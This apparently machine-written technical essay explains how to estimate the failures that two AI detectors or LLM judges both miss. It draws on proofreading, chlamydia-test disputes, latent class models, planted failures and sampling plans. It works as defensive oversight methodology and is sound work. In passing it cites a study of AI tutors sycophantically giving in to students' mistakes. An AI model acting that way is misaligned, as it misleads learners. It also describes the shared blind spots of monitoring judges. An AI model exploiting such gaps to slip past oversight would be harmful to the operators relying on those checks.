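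So even the better version missed 63% of the incomplete notes. Two detectors that each miss 63% of omissions will both miss about 40% of them if their errors are independent, and more if their errors are correlated. Physicians don't seem to have this weakness with omissions. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewing doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

### How far the pessimistic results carry over

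One objection to Kohli's result is that the task was ambiguous. A judge that chose a label favoured by 40 of the 100 annotators could still count as wrong, and two judges that made the same defensible choice would count as sharing an error. An operator looking for clear failures, such as a wrong account balance, might see much less correlation.

Kohli's data only partly support this objection. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes instead of 2.18, which implies an average correlation of about 0.30. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers about which of two replies is better, the panel was right 92.7% of the time, yet the correlation was 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 on a curated set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors, and only 0.19 on their noisiest dataset. The objection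 is stronger against Rao and Callison-Burch, because among cases rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed on.

Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess correctly. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them.

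Varied panels still catch many errors that a single model misses. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a test in which 11 models reviewed 200 mathematics papers containing 717 known issues. The best reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of them. The other ten found 90 of the 162 issues it missed, raising the total to 90%. No model found the remaining 72. If the other ten models had each missed two-thirds of those 162 issues independently, all 11 would have missed only about three. Most of the 72 were minor, and just one was serious. The models did worst on exaggerated claims in the papers' prose, where 21 of 131 went unnoticed by every model.

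When failures are clear-cut, recent models can miss so few that correlation hardly matters. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), language models reviewed hardware design code, including 114 faulty designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged all 114, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 113, and Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 110. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 could therefore share at most one miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the wrong reason for two of its flags, and an expert who checked only the stated reason might have dismissed them. The models also routinely rejected correct designs. A pair of such reviewers would let few faults through, but experts would have to read many correct designs on which the two disagreed, and the pair would wrongly block any correct design that both rejected.

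## What can be estimated without checking the agreed cases?

Having experts check agreed cases is expensive, so auditors may hope to estimate shared misses from the detectors' verdicts and the experts' rulings on the disagreements. Statisticians have devised several ways to do this, mainly for proofreading and medical testing. The best-known methods assume that the two detectors err independently. If the detectors tend to miss the same failures, these methods underestimate the shared misses. In the numerical example, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true number, and auditors could not detect the error from the data they have.

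### What two proofreaders leave behind

When two proofreaders read the same book, each finds some misprints that the other overlooks. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, used the overlap between their finds to estimate how many misprints both had overlooked. Let M be the unknown total, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second reader notice any given misprint. The first reader should find about Mp misprints and the second about Mq. If they work independently, about Mpq misprints should appear on both lists. Call the numbers they actually find a and b, and the number on both lists c. Then:

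M = (Mp × Mq) / Mpq ≈ ab / c

Together the readers have found a + b − c misprints. Subtracting this from the total gives the number that neither noticed:

unseen ≈ ab/c − (a + b − c) = (a − c)(b − c) / c

The estimated number of cases that both readers missed is the number that only the first reader found, multiplied by the number that only the second found, divided by the number that both found. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate wild animal populations. They mark the animals in one catch and count how many turn up in the next.

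An auditor can treat the two detectors as proofreaders of the same text and estimate how many failures both missed. In the numerical example with independent errors, A alone flags 180 failures, B alone flags 80 and both flag 720. The estimate is 180 × 80 / 720 = 20, which equals the true number.

The auditor has to count only the disagreements that experts have confirmed as failures. Putting all 2,101 and 2,991 disagreements into the formula would inflate the estimate to about 8,000 shared misses, because most of those outputs are false alarms. Disagreement-only review also leaves the cases that both detectors flag unconfirmed, but this changes the estimate much less. Counting all 779 of them as failures, when only 720 are, lowers it from 20 to 18.5.

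Correlated misses do far more damage:

| ρ among failures | Only A catches | Only B catches | Both catch | Polya's estimate of shared misses | True shared misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 180 | 80 | 720 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 132 | 32 | 768 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 108 | 8 | 792 | 1.1 | 92 |
| 0.667 (maximum) | 100 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

The formula multiplies the counts in the two disagreement cells and divides by the count in the both-flag cell. Correlation moves failures out of the disagreement cells and into the both-flag cell, so the estimate falls while the true number of failures that both detectors miss rises.

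The true number of shared misses equals Polya's estimate multiplied by an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (both catch × both miss) / (only A catches × only B catches)

The ratio is 1 if the misses are independent, about 12 at a correlation of 0.4, and 84 at a correlation of 0.6. An auditor can't calculate it from the audit's own data, because the formula includes the number that both detectors miss. The auditor could borrow a ratio from labelled data, but a ratio of 5 would raise an estimate of 5.5 to 27, and a ratio of 50 would raise it to 275. If the auditor is confident that the correlation is positive, Polya's figure is still useful as a rough minimum.

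Polya called independence "an essential assumption" but did not discuss what happens without it. A later model assumed that a reader has the same chance of noticing every misprint. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that its conclusions could be "extremely misleading" if some misprints are harder to notice than others. The same problem affects the overlap estimate. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard failures, the detectors err independently within each group, yet the pooled estimate is 5.5 instead of 68.

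In that example, an auditor who could tell the groups apart would get the right answer by applying the formula to each one:

| | Only A catches | Only B catches | Both catch | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy failures | 39.2 | 15.2 | 744.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard failures | 92.8 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Pooled | 132 | 32 | 768 | 5.5 | 68 |

The estimate is therefore worth calculating separately for each language, subject or type of output. A large rise in the total would suggest that difficulty varies between the groups. Even if the total doesn't rise, difficulty could still vary within each group for reasons the auditor hasn't recorded.

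### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Medical laboratories once tried to measure a test's accuracy by resolving disagreements between tests. Their standard test for chlamydia was culture, which involves growing the bacterium from a patient's swab. Culture rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections, according to the US CDC guidelines *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002). New tests that amplified the bacterium's genetic material could find some of these missed infections, but an evaluator who treated culture as the truth would count each one as a false positive.

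Most evaluators responded with discrepant analysis. They retested only the specimens on which the new test and culture disagreed, revised the record to match the retest, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They were trying to fix a real problem, for which *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67% because the comparison test is faulty.

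Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the corrected figures are too high, even if the retest is perfect. The retest can correct errors only where the two tests disagree, so an infected patient whom both tests miss is still recorded as uninfected. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) partly defended the method in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*. They found that under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, the bias in specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, was small. It was also generally smaller than the bias from treating culture results as correct.

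Hadgu rejected this conclusion in *Discrepant analysis* (1999), using a typical published example to argue that the overestimates could be large enough to matter clinically. Hadgu also argued that, in principle, a new test should have no part in deciding who is infected. In discrepant analysis it does, because its result determines which specimens are retested.

Hawkins and colleagues help explain how both sides could find supporting cases. Retesting the disagreements always raises the apparent accuracy, but the figures before the retest can be too high or too low, depending on which errors the comparison test makes. The increase may bring a figure that was much too low closer to the truth, but it makes one that was already too high worse. An evaluator who has checked only the disagreements can't tell which has happened.

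Applied to the numerical example, discrepant analysis treats every both-flag case as a failure and every both-pass case as sound. Detector A appears to catch 779 + 180 failures out of 779 + 180 + 80, or 92.3%. The same calculation gives these results for both detectors:

| | Truth | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with ρ = 0.4 among failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A's detection rate | 90% | 92.3% | 96.8% |
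| B's detection rate | 80% | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| A's false-alarm rate | 2% | 1.94% | 1.94% |
| B's false-alarm rate | 3% | 2.94% | 2.94% |

The estimated detection rates are too high, but the false-alarm rates are nearly right, in line with the defence of discrepant analysis. They are accurate only because the detectors rarely raise the same false alarm. If false alarms also had a correlation of 0.4, A's false-alarm rate would appear to be 1.0%, half the true figure. The error would look minor when expressed as specificity, which would appear to be 99% instead of 98%, but the estimate would miss half of the sound outputs that A wrongly flags.

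The bias also grows as failures become rarer. If only 100 of the 100,000 outputs were failures and all errors were independent, both detectors would flag 72 failures and about 60 sound outputs. Counting those 60 as failures would make B's detection rate appear to be 88.6% instead of 80%. This matters for AI audits because operators often use two detectors on systems that seldom fail.

### The regulator's position

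The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, advises manufacturers not to use discrepant analysis to calculate accuracy. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" and illustrates the problem with 220 people who take a new test and an older one:

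| New test | Older test | People | Actually have the condition |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition, or 86%. A perfect retest of the nine disagreements would show that the new test was right about eight. The corrected record would show 46 people with the condition, of whom the new test had detected 45, or 98%. The new test missed seven people, but the older test also missed six of them, so those six would not be retested.

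The agreement between the new test and the corrected record also rises, from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that even replacing the retest with a coin flip would raise this figure. Corrections can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, because nobody re-examines the agreements. An AI operator should be equally wary if a detector's measured accuracy rises after experts correct only the disagreements.

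The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving disagreements alone, even with a perfect retest. Evaluators must also establish the truth for at least some of the cases on which the tests agree, and some evaluations still omit this step. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022), a study in Chinese hospitals, used DNA sequencing only to settle disagreements between two amplification tests, then reported that one of them detected 100% of chlamydia infections in urine. This means that sequencing confirmed no infection that this test had missed and the other had found. An infection that both tests missed would not have been sequenced.

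If the experts judge the disagreements correctly, reviewing them supports two firm conclusions. The first is how many more failures one detector misses than the other. In the numerical example with independent errors, B misses 180 failures that A catches and A misses 80 that B catches, so B misses 100 more than A. With a correlation of 0.4, the two numbers are 132 and 32, and the difference is still 100. Shared misses add equally to both totals, so they don't affect the difference. An operator can therefore use disagreements to decide which detector misses fewer failures on the audited outputs, but not whether either is good enough.

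The other conclusion is an upper limit on each detector's accuracy. A's detection rate is highest if every agreed verdict is right, so it can't be above 92.3% with the counts from independent errors, or 96.8% with those from a correlation of 0.4. An operator who needs a detector to catch 98% of failures could reject A, but a high upper limit would be no reason to accept it.

### Models that treat the truth as unknown

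In a latent class model, the truth about each case is hidden ("latent"), and agreed verdicts can be wrong. The analyst looks for the failure rate and detector error rates that best reproduce how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

The counts from two detectors on one lot are not enough to estimate the failure rate and the detectors' error rates. The four cell counts must add up to the lot's size, so only three are free to vary. Even if the detectors' errors are independent, the analyst needs five quantities: the failure rate, two miss rates and two false-alarm rates. Allowing for one correlation between the detectors on failures and another on sound outputs raises the number to seven. Many combinations of these values would fit the same counts perfectly.

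Hui and Walter solved the first part of this problem in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) by adding a second population. Two populations provide six free counts. If the tests have the same error rates in both, there are six unknowns: four error rates and the share of people with the disease in each population. The equations then have a solution, as long as the disease is more common in one population than in the other and the tests err independently.

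Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match suggests that shared misses, which would have made the estimates too low, had little effect on them. This was fortunate, because both were skin tests, and Hui and Walter had argued that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

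With correlated detectors, the method can give a wrong answer that fits perfectly. Suppose the operator in the numerical example has a second stream of outputs, of which 5% are failures. On both streams A and B have their usual error rates, with a correlation of 0.4 among failures. If there is no sampling error, fitting the Hui–Walter model gives these results:

| | Truth | Fitted model |
|---|---:|---:|
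| Failure rate, first stream | 1.00% | 0.93% |
| Failure rate, second stream | 5.00% | 4.67% |
| A's miss rate | 10% | 3.8% |
| B's miss rate | 20% | 14.5% |
| Shared misses per 100,000 outputs, first stream | 68 | 5 |

The fitted model reproduces all eight cell counts exactly, so no test of fit could reject it. In effect, it counts most of the shared misses as sound outputs. The estimate of five is almost the same as Polya's because both methods rely on the same assumption.

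A second population may not be available in practice. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, was designed to compare live animals with animals at abattoirs. The disease turned out to be about equally common in both groups, so the researchers merged them and relied partly on prior assumptions about the tests and the disease.

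An AI operator could easily find two streams with different failure rates, such as a chatbot's replies in two languages. Each detector must also have the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both streams, which is harder to achieve. If the chatbot fails more often in Portuguese than in English because its training data included less Portuguese, the detectors may be worse in Portuguese for the same reason.

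Adding a third detector also gives the analyst enough equations. Three detectors produce eight combinations of verdicts, so there are seven free counts, and assuming independent errors leaves seven unknowns. However, this doesn't reveal whether A and B miss the same failures. Suppose a detector C has B's error rates but makes errors independently of both A and B. About 21% of the outputs that C flags are failures, compared with 0.2% of those it passes. C's verdicts therefore divide the lot into two populations with different failure rates, and the model again estimates A's miss rate at 3.8% and fits every count exactly.

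Four detectors give 15 free counts and nine unknowns, which leaves some information for checking whether the errors are independent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how well such checks work. They simulated 504,000 datasets with four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and fitted a model that assumed independence.

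Depending on the method, the checks detected a problem with the model in 65% to 74% of datasets. They identified the correlated pair in only 10% to 12%, and wrongly indicated a correlation between the other two tests in 50% to 65%. A likely reason is that the model classifies patients missed by both correlated tests as healthy. If the other two tests detect the disease in those patients, they appear to share false alarms. An operator who followed the checks would often replace the wrong detector.

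The independence model also overestimated the detection rates of the correlated tests, typically by about nine percentage points, and by 40 points or more in a small share of the simulations. These figures come from strong correlations, of 0.5 or 0.9, so weaker ones should cause less bias, though they would also be harder to detect.

More elaborate latent class models allow for correlation, but the analyst has to decide which detectors are correlated and how. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy figures, and it recommends reporting results for a range of models. That is sensible for an AI audit too, although the range could be very wide. In the two-stream example, it would have to include both 5 and 68 shared misses.

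Machine learning researchers often use a related method, Dawid–Skene, to combine labels from several annotators. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate how often two language models accept the same false claim. On a dataset of film reviews, the estimate was below the true rate for most pairs of models, whether it was based on the models' written verdicts or on probes of their internal activity.

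### Using contradictions to prove shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't assume independence. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims has accepted a false one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and this can be established without knowing which claim is false.

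The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. It is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the floor is 6%, while the real rate of shared errors is 10%.

The other four shared errors go undetected because at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so it was wrong twice without contradicting itself. If both models do this, their answers look the same as those of two correct models. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can raise the lower bound without some assumption about which claims are true.

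The proportion of shared errors that the floor captures depends heavily on the kind of detector. For the models' written verdicts, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a detector to be consistent removes the contradictions but not necessarily the errors, so a floor near zero doesn't show that shared errors are rare.

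The corresponding upper limit on the rate of shared errors is of little use. When two models both accept a claim, it could still be false, and the verdicts alone can't rule this out. The limit is therefore the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. For written verdicts, the median limit was between 71% and 94% across datasets, while the true rates were between 2% and 33%.

An operator could apply the idea to a chatbot by asking each LLM judge whether a reply follows the refund policy and, separately, whether it breaks the policy. If both judges answer "yes" to both questions, they must have made the same error on one of them. The operator wouldn't know whether both judges missed a violation or both raised a false alarm, but could send those replies to an expert. This finds some errors that disagreement-only review would miss, but requires running each judge twice.

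The questions need careful wording, because the guarantee fails if both claims in a pair can be true. For example, a judge could correctly accept both "some customers can get a refund" and "some customers cannot get a refund", even though they look like opposites. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from datasets with a suitable structure, but an operator would have to generate pairs for each kind of output.

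### Planting known failures

An operator can also create failures deliberately, mix them with ordinary outputs and count how many both detectors pass. Since the operator knows the truth about every planted case, this measures the shared-miss rate directly and includes any correlation. If both detectors miss a share m₁₂ of the planted failures, and at least one of them catches F real failures in the lot, then:

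estimated shared misses = F × m₁₂ / (1 − m₁₂)

In the numerical example with a correlation of 0.4, at least one detector catches 932 failures. If both detectors miss 6.8% of the planted failures, the estimated number of real failures that both miss is 932 × 0.068 / 0.932 = 68, which is correct. The operator must either have experts confirm the cases that both detectors flag or accept a small error from treating them all as genuine failures.

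This works only if the planted failures are as hard to detect as the real ones. The next table uses the easy and hard failures from the earlier example, in which a fifth of the real failures are hard:

| Planted failures | Share that both detectors miss | Estimated shared misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| All easy | 0.1% | 1 |
| One-fifth hard, like the real ones | 6.8% | 68 |
| Half hard | 16.9% | 189 |
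| All hard | 33.6% | 472 |

Planting more failures of the wrong kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. The FDA explains that a study that includes only very healthy and severely ill people leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose, so the test appears better than it will be in use. Similarly, an operator who plants only blatant failures will overestimate how well the detectors work.

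Real failures from past audits are unsuitable as planted cases if they were found through disagreement-only review. One detector caught each of them, so if the detectors haven't changed and give consistent verdicts, they won't both miss any of these failures when the operator runs them again. Failures that users reported after both detectors had passed them are more informative, but they represent only the kinds of failure that users notice and bother to report.

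Another experiment by Gorbett and colleagues suggests that known shared errors are an imperfect guide to unknown ones. They trained a classifier on cases where two models had accepted the same false claim, then used it to rank other claims that both models accepted. On new claims from the same dataset, it ranked a random shared error above a random true claim 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets it had not seen, it did so 64% to 66% of the time. The experiment didn't involve planted failures, but it shows that shared errors can differ considerably between domains.

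Planted failures are better suited to testing a specific suspicion. An operator who worries that neither detector has access to customers' accounts could plant 100 replies with wrong balances. If both detectors pass most of them, the operator has found a serious gap without needing to estimate how often such errors occur. But the planted cases won't include a type of failure that nobody has imagined, and the people who built the detectors are unlikely to have prepared for it either.

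## How many agreed cases must be sampled at random?

To repair a disagreement-only audit, experts also have to read a random sample of the cases that both detectors passed. In the numerical example, a sample of about 3,000 is enough to show that fewer than 0.1% of these cases are shared misses, if none of the sampled cases is a failure. A plan that also accepts most good lots needs about 6,700. The experts would then read 8% of all outputs with the smaller sample or 12% with the larger one, instead of 5%.

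### The procedure

An operator can run the repaired audit in five steps:

1. Set the highest rate of shared misses to tolerate among both-pass cases.
2. Choose a sample size n and an acceptance number c to suit that rate.
3. Once both detectors have judged the whole lot, draw n both-pass cases at random, giving each the same chance.
4. Mix these cases with the disagreements and hide the detectors' verdicts from the experts.
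5. Accept the lot if the experts find at most c failures in the sample. Otherwise, do what the operator decided in advance, such as withholding the lot or reading the remaining both-pass cases.

The rate in the first step is a share of both-pass cases, not of failures, so a low rate can still mean that both detectors missed a sizable share of the failures. In the example, a rate of 0.1% means 94 shared misses, nearly a tenth of the lot's 1,000 failures. An operator who could tolerate only 30 shared misses would have to set the limit at about 0.03%.

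Failures are so rare among the cases both detectors pass that experts who read only those cases may stop looking carefully. With a correlation of 0.4, about one both-pass case in 1,400 is a failure. Mixing 2,995 of these cases with all the disagreements raises the failure rate in what the experts read to about one in 48.

Extra information can also sway a reviewer. *PaperAnchor* (2026) had language models audit numbers that AI agents had written into drafts. In an early audit, the models could read the recipes that came with the numbers. A second audit of the contested items, without the recipes, disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported in the early one. This result is only suggestive for human experts, and verdicts on contested items are the most likely to change.

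The operator has to set the decision rule before anyone reads the sample. Otherwise, the operator will be tempted to excuse a failure as untypical or to keep sampling until the result looks better.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of both-pass cases are failures, a random sample of n contains none with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed to rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence:

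n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Rate of shared misses to rule out | Sample needed, with no failures |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 |

As with other sampling plans, these sample sizes hardly grow with the size of the lot, so small services must review a larger share of their outputs. An operator with 10,000 outputs a week would need to read about 2,500 of them, or a quarter, to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Pooling several weeks' samples would help, but only if the system and its detectors had not changed.

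If a random sample of n agreed cases contains no errors, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate among agreed cases. Published samples are often too small to show that this rate is low. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two Claude models to judge whether AI agents had correctly explained security flaws in code. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers checked 25 of the agreed verdicts at random and upheld all of them.

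That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 11% among the agreed reports, or about 230 wrong verdicts. The judges disagreed on only about 66 reports, less than a third as many. Yang and colleagues say their sample doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports agreement on all 40 rechecked items in a study of AI code review, but notes that the true disagreement rate could still be about 7%. Ruling out the error rate that mattered, around 0.5%, would have taken 598 items. The second opinion also came from another model, which might repeat the first one's errors. In their product-label audit, Scarinci and colleagues found no errors in a sample of 100 unanimous labels, but the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 135 wrong labels.

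Small samples are much better at revealing a serious problem than at ruling one out. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge monitoring a transaction system caught none of 23 confirmed defects in one batch, which was enough to show that it detected at most about 13% of such defects.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found a serious problem by sampling 100 agreed cases at random. Two LLM judges assessed whether AI tutors were giving in to students' mistakes, and human reviewers examined all 530 disagreements along with the 100 sampled cases. The reviewers overturned ten of the sampled cases, all of which both judges had passed, so the error rate among agreed cases was probably between 5% and 18%. The reviewers' labels replaced the judges' labels on those ten cases, but similar errors in agreed cases outside the sample remained uncorrected.

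### Plans that spare good lots

A plan that accepts only a clean sample is hard on good lots. The next table compares it with a larger plan that allows three failures, using the binomial formula:

| ρ among failures | Shared misses | Share of both-pass cases | Chance of acceptance, n = 2,995, c = 0 | Chance of acceptance, n = 6,680, c = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 0.021% | 53% | 94% |
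| 0.4 | 68 | 0.072% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 92 | 0.098% | 5% | 11% |

The smaller plan rejects the lot with a correlation of 0.4 about 88.5% of the time, but it also rejects the lot with independent errors 47% of the time. An operator whose detectors were working as well as they could would see a rejection nearly every other week and might soon start ignoring rejections.

Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for a plan that limits both risks. Start with c = 0. Find the largest sample that still accepts good lots often enough, and the smallest that accepts bad lots rarely enough. If the smallest is no larger than the largest, use it. If not, raise c by one and try again. Suppose that the plan must accept at least 95% of lots with a rate of 0.02% and at most 10% of lots with a rate of 0.1%. To the nearest ten, the search goes as follows:

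| c | Largest n that spares good lots | Smallest n that stops bad lots |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 260 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 1,780 | 3,890 |
| 2 | 4,090 | 5,320 |
| 3 | 6,830 | 6,680 |

The two requirements first become compatible at c = 3, with a sample of about 6,680.

Both plans reject the lot with 68 shared misses more often than they accept it, even though its rate of 0.072% is acceptable under the operator's 0.1% limit. An operator who considers 68 shared misses too many would need to set a lower limit and review a larger sample. Distinguishing a lot with 68 shared misses from one with 20, at the same two risks, would take a sample of about 12,400 both-pass cases, with the lot accepted if at most five are failures.

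A rejection can require far more reading than the sample itself. If experts respond by reading every remaining both-pass case, they read an average of n + (1 − P)(N − n) cases, where P is the chance of acceptance and N is the number of both-pass cases. *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses this formula for factories that fully inspect rejected lots. With independent errors, the plan with c = 0 would average about 46,000 readings a week because it rejects so many good lots. The plan with c = 3 would average about 11,600, even though its sample is larger.

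When the lot passes, experts read about 8,000 outputs with the smaller plan and 11,700 with the larger one, including the disagreements. This saves 92% or 88% of the reading, less than the original 95%, but it also sets a limit on shared misses. If a disagreement takes five times as long to judge as an agreed case, sampling reduces the saving less, from about 79% of the experts' time to 77% or 74%.

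A sequential test can reduce the sample by letting the auditor stop early. After each reading, the auditor compares the results so far with what a good lot and a bad lot would produce, and stops once the evidence clearly favours one. For the same rates and risks as in the search, the auditor could accept after about 2,800 readings with no failures, and each failure would add about 2,000 readings to that number. The auditor could reject after two failures in the first 400 readings. A lot with a failure rate of 0.02% would need about 4,200 readings on average, instead of 6,680.

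Klie and colleagues recommend capping a sequential test at the single-sample size, since a lot of middling quality could otherwise keep the test going for a very long time. In their simulations on the larger of two datasets, a sequential test with early stopping needed 155 readings on average, compared with 305 for the single sample. Experts must read the cases in random order for the test to work, which makes it awkward to divide the reading among a large team.

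### A filter that passed its audit

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) reports a careful audit of cases that automated reviewers had set aside. Two separate model reviews screened 7,509 public records for reports of a particular kind of bug in the software that compiles and runs AI models, and a third settled disagreements. The models excluded 6,729 records, and human reviewers found 264 genuine reports among the other 780.

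The team then drew 600 of the excluded records at random. They had already fixed the definitions and the models' decisions, and had set the passing limit at 21 genuine reports among the 600. Two people judged every record without seeing the models' decisions or reasons, or each other's labels. They agreed on 592 records before discussing the rest.

They found four genuine reports, so the filter easily passed. Scaling up gives 6,729 × 4/600, or about 45 missed reports, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. The filter therefore kept about 85% of the genuine reports, though the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

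Li and colleagues wanted evidence that at least 95% of exclusions were correct, which is a much looser rule than it sounds. The filter would still have passed with 21 genuine reports in the sample, even though that would have meant an estimated 236 or so missed reports, almost as many as the 264 it had kept. When most cases are sound, an operator should convert any percentage into a number of failures before adopting it as a limit.

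The team drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one genuine reports. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have seen no sign of a problem, but finding no genuine reports in 200 records can't rule out about 100 missed reports.

This audit differs slightly from a sample of both-pass cases because some of the exclusions had been disagreements that the third model resolved. At most 435 of the 6,729 exclusions were resolved this way, so the estimate mainly reflects records that both reviews excluded. Li and colleagues have not published the list of sampled records or the individual human labels, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not how the sample was drawn. An operator who expects outside scrutiny should keep the list and the labels.

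### Estimating the overall failure rate

The sampling plan gives a verdict on the shared misses. Operators often want an estimate of the system's overall failure rate as well, and they can get one by combining the cells of the table. Let W be the share of all outputs in a cell, n the number that experts read there and d the number of those that are failures:

estimated failure rate = sum over the cells of W · d / n

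The estimate weights each cell by its size, however many of its cases the experts read. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimator to audit language models, grouping answers by the model's stated confidence. The models were often badly overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the confidence ratings only sort the answers into groups, and a random sample from each group measures that group's accuracy.

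Where should the readings go? The estimate is most precise if each cell's sample is proportional to W × S, where S is the standard deviation within the cell, √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate of p. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With a correlation of 0.4, it gives:

| Cell | W | Failure rate | S | W × S | Share of readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both pass | 94.2% | 0.072% | 0.027 | 0.0253 | 70% |
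| Disagreement | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.178 | 0.0089 | 24% |
| Both flag | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0.258 | 0.0021 | 6% |

Both-pass cases are the most uniform, but there are so many of them that a small error in their estimated failure rate has a large effect on the estimated total. A disagreement is about 45 times as likely to be a failure as a both-pass case, so disagreements are the best place to find failures. But they make up only 5% of the lot, so reviewing them alone gives a poor estimate of total failures.

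The next table shows what four designs would achieve with 8,000 readings:

| Design | Both-pass cases read | Disagreements read | Both-flag cases read | Margin of error (95%) | Failures found among disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample, cells ignored | 7,534 | 400 | 66 | ±0.21 points | 13 |
| Same sample, weighted by cell | 7,534 | 400 | 66 | ±0.11 points | 13 |
| All disagreements and both-flag cases | 2,178 | 4,995 | 827 | ±0.11 points | 164 |
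| Neyman allocation | 5,570 | 1,960 | 470 | ±0.07 points | 64 |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate but leaves 100 failures among the disagreements unfound. An operator who needs to correct those failures will read every disagreement anyway. The disagreements then add no sampling error, and any further reading should go to cases that both detectors passed.

An audit can estimate the overall failure rate precisely and still leave the number of shared misses, the failures that both detectors passed, very uncertain. Suppose that experts read every case that at least one detector flagged and find 932 failures, then find five more in a sample of 6,680 cases that both detectors passed. The estimate is about 70 shared misses, with a 95% interval of 23 to 165. The overall failure rate is then between 0.96% and 1.10%, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the upper bound on the number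 of failures that reached users unseen is about seven times the lower bound.

Neyman allocation also depends on failure rates that the operator doesn't know yet. Choi and colleagues estimate them from a pilot sample of ten cases per group, adding a small correction so that a pilot with no failures doesn't give an estimate of zero. This works for models that are often wrong, but shared misses are so rare that past audits are a better guide. If a pilot of ten both-pass cases found no failures, the corrected rate would be 4.5%, over 60 times the true rate, and nearly all the remaining readings would go to that group.

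An imperfect allocation may not matter much. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a set of exam questions, 80.5% of which it answered correctly. With 200 readings, the typical error was 2.41 percentage points under ideal Neyman allocation and 2.46 when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. Sampling the same number from every group was much worse, at 4.56 points, because it used too many readings on tiny groups.

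### Reading more of the suspicious cases

Many detectors produce a score as well as a verdict, and a both-pass case that barely passed is more likely to be a failure than one that passed easily. Experts can read more of the suspicious cases without biasing the estimate, provided the operator knows every case's probability of selection and none of those probabilities is zero. Each failure in the sample then counts as 1 divided by its probability of selection.

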